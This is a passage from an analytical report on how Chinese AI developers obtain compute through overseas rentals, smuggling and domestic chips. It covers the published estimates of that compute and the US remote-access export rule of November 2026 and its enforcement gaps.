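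Those quantities of data and computing power are enough to train a serious language model. V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens take up about 59 terabytes at four bytes each and would have fitted on the drives. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Three hundred servers usually contain 2,400 chips, which could have completed a V3-sized run in 48 days if they were H100s. Huang and Lin do not name the developer or the model, so the case shows that the method works but not how good the model was.

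The engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be difficult once the data had left China. This is a bigger problem for early experiments, in which researchers keep changing the data, than for a long final run with settled plans. The developer first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary, then switched to a Malaysian company at the data centre's request, in the hope of attracting less scrutiny.

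Chinese law imposes a more lasting limit on training abroad. Technology companies may not take private data out of the country, according to industry insiders quoted in The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). A model trained on a Chinese bank's customer records, for example, has to be trained in China. The restriction should matter much less for pre-training on public text, which takes most of the compute. A company can pre-train a model in Johor, then bring the parameters back to China and customise the model on a smaller cluster.

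### The *Financial Times* report on offshore training

The Irish Times article reprints a *Financial Times* report from November 2025, the main source for the claim that leading Chinese companies train their best models abroad. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest large language models in Southeast Asia. Its sources were two people with direct knowledge, who said offshore training had steadily increased after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to OODA Loop's *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

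Later evidence makes the *Financial Times* report more credible, at least for Alibaba. The Megaspeed records show Alibaba arranging access to enough chips for large training runs, and five people described the Johor operation to the *New York Times*. Neither source identifies a model that Alibaba trained there. For ByteDance, the Aolani plan mentions research and development, but it came after the *Financial Times* report, so it can't confirm what the company was doing in 2025.

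The records also suggest that the move abroad began before the H20 restriction. Megaspeed recorded monthly computing agreements with Apex worth $14 million to $16 million each in late 2024, and the large Blackwell deposits date from March 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, $15 million buys 7.5 million chip-hours, more than two and a half times the number used to train V3. The newspaper's sources described an increase after April, which is consistent with these dates. But the H20 restriction looks like an additional reason to rent abroad, since companies that wanted chips faster than the H20 already had one.

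DeepSeek was the exception to training abroad. It had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US bans and trained its model in China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. This matches DeepSeek's own account of V3 and R1.

The explanation probably doesn't apply to V4, which DeepSeek released five months after the report. If DeepSeek trained V4 on the Blackwells that left traces in the model's parameters, it must have either obtained smuggled chips or used chips abroad, as its competitors have.

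## Estimates of how much computing power China has and rents

Chinese developers own some chips, rent others and probably use many smuggled ones. Nobody publishes a total, so researchers have estimated it from company filings, indictments and press reports. In 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk put it at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. Rentals abroad made up a little over a million of that, more than any other source, and are the least certain part of the estimate.

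### Simulating what nobody reports

Suppose an analyst estimates that 40 to 150 dealers sell smuggled chips in China, and that each sells 200 to 12,000 a year. Multiplying the lowest values gives 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the highest gives 1.8 million. That range is too wide to be useful, and it overstates the uncertainty, because the two inputs are unlikely to both be at their lowest or both at their highest.

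A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for uncertainty in an estimate's inputs. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, which sets how likely each value is. A computer then draws a random value from each distribution and calculates the total. ChinaTalk repeated this 200,000 times for smuggled chips. The middle result is the median estimate, and discarding the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results leaves a 90% interval.

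The interval reflects the analyst's combined uncertainty about the inputs. If the guess about the number of dealers is wrong, more draws won't correct the error.

### Two routes to the number of smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It based this figure on two counts, one of diverted chips and one of chips that users in China obtain, usually from dealers, which it calls resale. Every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two counts should give about the same total.

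Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips starts from publicly alleged cases, which total about 280,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for Supermicro and Megaspeed chips that may never have reached China, then takes off roughly another fifth for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that journalists or prosecutors have discovered. It uses a median detection rate of about 25%, and gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

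In a simplified version of the calculation, counting three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips gives about 190,000 H100e, which the discount for reporting errors lowers to 150,000. The true total is then about 610,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10% and 190,000 at 80%. The full simulation gave a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate could account for nearly all of the interval's width.

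Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expected the rate for chips to be higher than for drugs because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can also uncover that person's earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but tax evasion may be easier to detect than smuggling because tax authorities already know who the taxpayers are.

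For the resale route, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Middle values of about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, which raises the total to about 145,000. A few very large dealers could push the total much higher. The *Financial Times* reported that one, called Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months. This route gave a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

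Epoch AI then averaged random draws from its estimates for the two routes, giving more weight to diversion because indictments state specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which raise the average more than low values reduce it.

Averaging also narrowed the interval, because a very high draw from one method is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods are wrong for different reasons. But they share some evidence, since five cases appear in both datasets and the chips on sale in China may include Supermicro's. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger than the published interval.

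### Other estimates of smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), gives a median of about 140,000 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The simulation covers two smuggling methods. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk from server makers and sending part of each purchase to China.

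CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS acknowledged that this is weak support for the estimate, because sellers can exaggerate and several may advertise the same servers.

Epoch AI compared its own medians with the other two.

| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
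|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in total computing power than in number of chips because the researchers assumed different mixes of chip models. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67% and a larger share of the slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed a larger share of Blackwells than ChinaTalk did.

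Epoch AI modelled its resale route largely on the CNAS work, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 unchanged, so the three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk also counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, although about a third of them were A100s. Correcting this would lower its smuggling total by almost 40,000 H100e, which is small next to the other uncertainties. A single new case, the Supermicro indictment, made a larger difference, raising ChinaTalk's simulated estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

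### Adding up China's chips

ChinaTalk combined its smuggling figure with estimates for three other sources.

| Source | H100e | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
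| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and disclose much about their sales to China in their filings. Nearly half of that figure comes from 1.5 million H20s, which are much better suited to inference than to training. Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the domestic chips. Analysts know roughly how many Huawei has shipped, but ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips match their specifications in practice.

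For rentals, ChinaTalk set a range for each known overseas cluster and for other data centres in America, Europe and Asia, then applied a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The better-documented clusters (INF Tech's, Tencent's, Alibaba's and the one ByteDance plans with Aolani) add up to at most 185,000 H100e, less than a fifth of the estimated million. Most of the rest must come from ByteDance's cluster with Oracle, less well-documented rentals and the multiplier. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

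The overall interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million is almost exactly what you get by adding up the low ends and the high ends of the four separate intervals. The total would be as low as 1.8 million only if all four sources were at their lowest at once. If the errors are independent, the overall interval is therefore wider than a true 90% interval. The extra width is still reasonable, given how much of the sum depends on judgement.

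### A second estimate with the same answer

A day after the supply-side count, a colleague at ChinaTalk published an estimate based on what Chinese companies and users do with AI. It also came to about 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand.

The calculation goes as follows:

- Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services keep an average of 237,000 H100e busy with inference.
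- Inference chips are in use about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
- Chinese developers use about 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. A training chip supplies about 2,336 useful hours a year, so this takes 128,000 H100e.
- Together, inference and training need at least 558,000 H100e.
- Only about 20% of China's whole stock is in use at any moment, the rest being in transit, in reserve or not yet running. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

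The last step multiplies the result by five, which assumes a 20% share, based on conversations and other people's estimates. ChinaTalk considered shares from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Any share from about 12% to 31% would have put the total inside the supply-side interval, so the two methods were likely to roughly agree even if neither was right.

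The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already include chips that are waiting for requests or for the next training run, and the 20% figure allows for idle chips again. Training uses an average of about 34,000 H100e over a full year, so only about 271,000 are working at any moment. If that is 20% of the stock, China has only about 1.4 million H100e. The exact match with the supply-side estimate therefore adds little support.

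A reader commenting on the supply-side article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs almost one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so if the official figure uses that precision, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, compared with a total of 1.82 million for ChinaTalk's three sources of compute inside China. The comment doesn't give the precision or explain which chips the government counted. At 8-bit precision, the official figure would equal only about 800,000 H100e.

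### How much China would lose without rentals

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets bounds on China's rentals instead of simulating them. The lower bound, 670,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), comes from reported rentals. The upper bound is the computing power available to rent. It starts with the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, about 20 million H100e. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and further exclusions leave about 9 million.

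Chinese companies could have reached the upper bound only by renting every available chip in the world, so it doesn't indicate the likely number. King thought the true number was probably near 670,000 if the reports were accurate. But some deals go unreported, and some of the reported clusters may be unfinished.

If Chinese developers lost all their rented chips and replaced none, ChinaTalk's total would fall 36%, from 2.84 million to 1.82 million H100 equivalents. With the other sources held at their central estimates, the loss would be 25% at the low end of the interval for rented chips and 50% at the high end.

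Other percentages look larger because they compare rentals with a smaller base. King wrote that renting could raise China's compute by over 60%, or by at least 80% on ChinaTalk's rental figure. These are increases on what China has without renting, whereas the 36% is a share of the total including rentals. After an 80% increase, rentals would make up 44% of the total. King's percentages also imply a base of about 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e, which is below 1.82 million and close to estimates of what Chinese companies own without smuggled chips.

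Epoch AI described its estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100 equivalents, as roughly a third of China's total, but that total left out rented chips. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of one million rented H100 equivalents would lower the smuggled share to less than a quarter.

All these estimates describe roughly the end of 2025. A newer estimate from the Institute for Progress, reported via the *South China Morning Post* in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), puts the compute available to China in October 2026 at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million accessed remotely. Losing all rented compute would therefore reduce the total by only 22%. The institute expected rentals to reach 2.8 million of 8.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, bringing their share back up to 32%.

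### From chips to training runs

Converting chips into a training run takes one multiplication. An H100's 16-bit peak is about 10^15 operations per second, and V3 averaged about 35% of its chips' 16-bit peak, not counting attention. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100e running for 90 days would perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 80 times V3's pre-training and 28 times V4-Pro's. By the same formula, all 2.84 million H100e could perform 7.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and the 1.82 million that would remain without rentals could perform 4.9 × 10^27. Neither training run could happen, because dozens of companies hold the chips in hundreds of buildings and need most of them for other work.

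ChinaTalk estimates from the demand side that inference accounts for 77% of the minimum number of chips China needs. It puts all training in the country at only 128,000 H100e, divided among five major developers, ten smaller ones, state bodies and others. A developer with a fifth of those chips could complete a training run of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, seven times the compute of V4-Pro's run. The 128,000 figure is uncertain because ChinaTalk extrapolated it from V3's chip-hours, raised by half on the guess that Chinese developers understate their use.

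Demand for inference is also growing. ChinaTalk notes that the number of tokens AI models process worldwide has risen about fivefold a year. At that rate, China's inference needs would grow in a year from 431,000 to about 2.2 million H100e, unless the computing power needed per token fell. That is more than the 1.82 million H100e China has without rentals.

For a large training run, the size of the biggest single site matters more than the national total. The table applies the same formula to some of the largest sites, including the Malaysian campus listed in Epoch AI's data centre directory as *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) states that Horinger has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, an American data centre, and the table's figure for Colossus 2 is calculated from that ratio.

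| Site | Chips | H100e | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 108,000 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Nvidia | 584,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Not given | about 1.2 million | 3 × 10^27 |

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) names ByteDance as a possible owner and user of the chips at the Ulanqab campus, but calls this speculative. If the Huawei chips run as efficiently as V3's Nvidia chips did, the campus could pre-train a model with about 30 times V4-Pro's compute in three months. Losing every overseas rental would therefore not stop a Chinese developer from training a model like V4-Pro. The handicap would be much more serious for a run that takes Colossus 2 three months, which would take the Ulanqab campus more than two and a half years. Epoch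 AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

Rentals may matter more for training than would be expected from their 36% share, because they could give a Chinese developer more compute at a single site. The Malaysian campus has over five times the compute of the VNET campus, all of it estimated to come from Nvidia chips. A Chinese developer that rented a fifth of it would have more compute in one place than at either Inner Mongolian site. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips, so the campus is not evidence of Chinese rentals.

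In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers the objection that the Chinese government could try to make the national total more useful by pooling chips. Li (2026) reports in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* that China's current five-year plan includes a network connecting computing facilities across the country. Such a network could send inference requests to distant sites and free the best clusters for training. Combining Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia with smuggled Blackwells elsewhere in a single training run would be much harder, because the chips differ and the links between sites are slow.

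### China's share of the world's compute

Published figures for China's share range from 5% to 21%, mostly because they count different things.

| Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | AI chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
| 14% | Owned, smuggled and rented AI chips, compared with a world total of 20 million H100e | Calculated from ChinaTalk |
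| About 10% | AI compute, estimated from customs records | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| 21% | "Global computing capacity" | Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which also found that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. The October analysis relied on Taiwan's export records, because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips there. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports its estimate that China had 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power. This implies that the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. The United States acquired 72% of the compute added since 2022 and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026.

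Wu's figure, which Li reports alongside 46% for the United States, appears to cover computing in general. Ordinary servers are of little use for training large models, so the figure is a poor guide to computing power for AI.

The world total of 20 million H100e is out of date. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At those rates, the total would have reached 43 to 54 million by October 2026. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million for China would be 9% to 11% of that, in line with the October customs analysis.

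The American lead also depends on what the comparison includes. Parrack puts it at nine to one for all AI compute. The Institute for Progress study gives sixteen to one for training compute, according to ServerNews. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

### What cloud companies could report

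Cloud companies already have much of the missing information. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* points out that providers can measure each customer's compute from ordinary billing records. But King knew of no provider that shares its Chinese customers' total compute with the public or the US government, and CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) describes a lack of appropriate oversight. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas in August 2026.

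If providers had to report chip types, hours and locations for customers with headquarters in China, the government could replace the range of 670,000 to 9 million with something close to a count. It could also see whether a million H100e were split among fifty customers with 20,000 each or between two with 500,000 each. The second case matters far more for frontier training. The pattern of use would also give clues to its purpose, because a training run keeps a fixed block of chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand for inference falls when users are asleep.

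Reports would miss customers who hid behind shell companies unless providers checked who owned those companies. US officials would also need the cooperation of providers in Malaysia, Japan and elsewhere. Billing records can't show how many smuggled chips are running inside China, so the estimate of that number would still depend on a guess about the detection rate.

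## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

For years a cloud company outside China needed no US permission to rent its Nvidia chips to a Chinese developer. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and finds that the new rule narrows the old position without fully overturning it. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before delivering chips that certain customers will use remotely on a large scale.

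### What needs a licence

The US export rule 15 CFR 744.24 took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or a Country Group D:5 state, such as China. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The requirement covers exports of the chips, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a country.

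Whether the rule covers a data centre depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on where the data centre is. A Japanese company's site in Sydney is covered if it rents enough chips to Tencent. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the restriction covers data centres "wherever located", although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

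The rule covers inference as well as training, so chips that run a Chinese chatbot for users in Jakarta count towards the 12 million along with the chips that train it. The only exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees. BIS considers these a smaller threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommending videos.

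US export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster points out that suppliers can't use that exemption here, so the rule still covers a Taiwanese server that contains a controlled chip.

A licence can also become necessary after delivery. For example, a Japanese operator might buy 5,000 B200s for local customers and sign up a large Chinese developer a year later. The operator would need a licence before giving that developer access to the chips, even if it had no part in the original export.

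Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The penalty probably takes this form because the chips are already in place and their use hasn't changed, so there is no new export or transfer to license. The threat is serious for cloud companies that want Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much weaker for those that can manage with the chips they have.

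BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban these rentals. How much compute Chinese developers lose will depend on how many licences BIS grants. For the newest chips, the rule's wording is more lenient than the policy on direct sales to China, which offers case-by-case review only up to the level of the H200. The remote-access rule also offers it for rentals of B200s and B300s.

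### How much compute stays below the threshold

Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data centre can provide without a licence. The last column below shows how long that many chips would take to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Time for a V3-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
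| H100, H200 or H800 | 15,800 | 760 | 5 months |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 | 5 months |
| B300 | 56,000 | 210 | 8 months |

The B300's 4-bit speed raises its total processing performance (TPP) but doesn't help most training, so a customer who wanted the most training power below the threshold would rent H200s or B200s.

The same arithmetic shows which known clusters are large enough for the rule to cover. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on its own chips, so the first two rows show how the rule would apply to a company that rented the same hardware abroad.

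| Cluster | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reinforcement learning for R1 | 512 H800s | 8 million | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek, V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 GB200s | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, through Datasection (upper limit) | 5,000 B200s and 10,000 B300s | 740 million | 62 |
| ByteDance, through Aolani (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

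Every large rental deal with a known chip count is far above the threshold. Even INF Tech would have to cut its cluster by about six-sevenths to fall below it.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not how long they can use it. A company that rents 760 H100s for a year gets 6.7 million chip-hours, more than enough for two V3-sized runs. Training a model like V4-Pro on the same chips would take about 14 months, by which time it might be out of date. A run a hundred times the size of V3's would take 42 years. The threshold therefore allows slow training of models like V3 but rules out frontier-sized runs at a single unlicensed site.

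BIS set the threshold at 760 H100s, well below what some analysts had suggested. In May 2026 Tan proposed that the agency scrutinise only clusters with enough compute to train frontier-scale models. The lower threshold also covers companies that fine-tune models or serve a moderate number of users. This creates more licensing work but makes evasion harder, because a customer has to split a large cluster into many more pieces to stay below the threshold.

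It is not entirely clear how BIS will add up computing power. The total covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. The firm's account suggests that all the relevant customers at a site count together. In that case, two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit. But BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power provided to "an entity", in the singular. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way computing power is added up as key subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

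### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees an above-normal risk that buyers there will divert chips. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

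Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption doesn't cover the remote-access rule. Oracle could receive chips for its site in Johor without a Malaysia licence, but it would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it intended to rent enough of them to ByteDance.

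The countries on the list appear in much of the evidence on smuggling and rentals. INF Tech's chips are in Indonesia, and Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that operates mainly in Malaysia. Datasection's sites for Tencent are in Japan and Australia, which are in neither group of restricted countries, so only the remote-access provision covers them.

For these five countries, BIS no longer depends on the supplier knowing about a Chinese customer. It can ask about customers before any chips leave and attach conditions to the licence. This may be the more effective half of the rule in Southeast Asia, because a seller can't claim not to know which country it is shipping to.

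### Where the rule could fail

The largest legal gap is inside the United States, where selling chips to a data centre is not an export, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. Tan thinks Chinese developers probably rent some chips in the United States already, though the evidence is thin. He suggests that most have preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. A restriction that covers only foreign data centres gives them a reason to rent in the United States instead.

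Outside the United States, much depends on what suppliers know. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. But if a customer lies convincingly in response to reasonable questions, the supplier may not have committed a violation, even though the customer can still use the chips.

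Customers can tell such lies in several ways. Tan mentions anonymous shell companies, and virtual private networks that disguise a user's location. Recent deals have also used intermediaries with less obvious links to China. Datasection's big customer paid through a Tokyo company, and a Chinese developer in Malaysia switched from its own Singaporean subsidiary to a local firm. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so an intermediary offers no legal protection, but it does make the true customer harder to find.

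A developer could also rent from many providers at once. Ten unconnected data centres with 750 H100s each would supply 7,500 chips, more than three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and every site would be below the threshold. This would work well for serving customers and running separate experiments, but slow links between the sites would make it a poor way to do one large training run. Connecting the sites closely enough to train one model might also make them "linked data centres", although each provider would see only its own part of the job.

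The exception for recommender systems creates a similar problem, because a customer can use the same chips to run a video recommender and train a language model on the same day. Cloud providers can monitor their customers' work but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. A provider that relies on the exception would therefore need evidence of what the chips are doing, such as whether they stay equally busy around the clock.

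BIS has to check all this with limited staff. According to Tan, assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, show that enforcing controls on physical chips had already stretched BIS. It must now review applications for five more countries and for any data centre abroad with large Chinese customers. Cloud companies will have to do much of the daily checking, and they lose money whenever they turn a customer away.

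The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce the rule but didn't write it. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The government also issued the 132-page rule without the usual public comment period beforehand. Both facts raise the chance of unclear wording that BIS will have to correct later, though neither makes the rule invalid.

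The legal status of earlier data centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access is already in dispute. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about it. Data centre operators can cite BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, while BIS can cite its May 2025 warning to exporters.

The disagreement affects compliance as well as past liability. An operator that applies for a licence has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers. If it fears that BIS will treat its earlier service to them as a violation, it may end the contract quietly, or continue it and hope nobody notices. A clear promise not to penalise operators that come forward would probably bring in more applications and better information about who has been renting what.

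### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would change the legal meaning of an export to include remote access to computing power, so that BIS could regulate the rental itself. The House passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

The bill would add most where the November rule is weakest. It would let BIS restrict rentals from data centres inside the United States, and act against a foreign provider whose chips arrived years ago without having to find a new export or transfer. Cloud companies would have to verify that their customers were either unrestricted or licensed. US and foreign companies that failed to comply could face civil and criminal penalties. The bill would also settle the question BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions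 left open, at least for future rentals.

BIS would have to issue regulations under the bill's new powers before any customer was cut off, and it would face the same difficulties with shell companies and divided workloads. The broader powers would also let BIS regulate more ordinary businesses. Tan notes that policymakers may want to spare foreign companies that use American clouds for streaming video or storing files, and suggests limiting the controls to chips faster than such services need.

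In May 2026 Tan described the bill as having wide support in both parties but facing resistance from industry groups and foreign governments. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Members could also attach it to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and which often includes measures that have stalled elsewhere. On 3 December 2026 Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in that bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

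### The argument over cloud controls

Supporters argue that if a Chinese company may not buy a chip because of what it could do with it, letting the company use the same chip over the internet makes little sense. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that large amounts of compute could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI.

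Renting chips abroad is not quite the same as having them in China, however. The US government can't control a chip in Shenzhen, but it can press a provider in Johor to cut off a customer. Tan suggests that Washington may have left the cloud open deliberately, to keep that option, watch Chinese companies and preserve sales. Renting also doesn't give China's armed forces chips to put in drones. These differences justify treating rentals somewhat more leniently, but they matter little for training, because the customer can download the finished model and then no longer needs the provider.

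The intelligence argument is weaker than it first appears. US law lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so it could learn what Chinese customers on American clouds are building. But many of the reported rentals are with Indonesian, Japanese and Singaporean companies, and Tan says Chinese developers chose foreign data centres partly to avoid this kind of surveillance. In August 2026 a US agency was still trying to map the rentals, which suggests that open access had not given Washington a clear view. American agencies might learn more if the rule pushes some customers towards data centres in the United States.

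Supporters and sceptics of the rule both make arguments about bargaining power. The Trump administration has used its control over export licences in negotiations, and Tan reports that suspending some newly expanded controls helped it secure continued access to Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Supporters argue that an offer to license H200s is worth more to Beijing if Chinese companies can't rent better chips in Malaysia. Sceptics reply that the United States can cut off cloud access only once, and should save the threat until Chinese AI is more dangerous. Case-by-case licensing partly addresses this objection, because BIS can approve, refuse or delay individual rentals as relations change. But each approval weakens the restriction, and companies may hesitate to invest in data centres if their main customer's access could be used as leverage in negotiations.

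China could retaliate. In 2025 the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, and Beijing responded to this and to high US tariffs with sweeping limits on rare earth exports. The two governments then suspended the extension and the rare earth limits for a year. China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend.

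Beijing first responded to the November rule with a warning. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of US law to govern business in other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry asked for talks and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", but did not specify any (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, which gave Beijing a reason both to sound firm and to leave room for a deal (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

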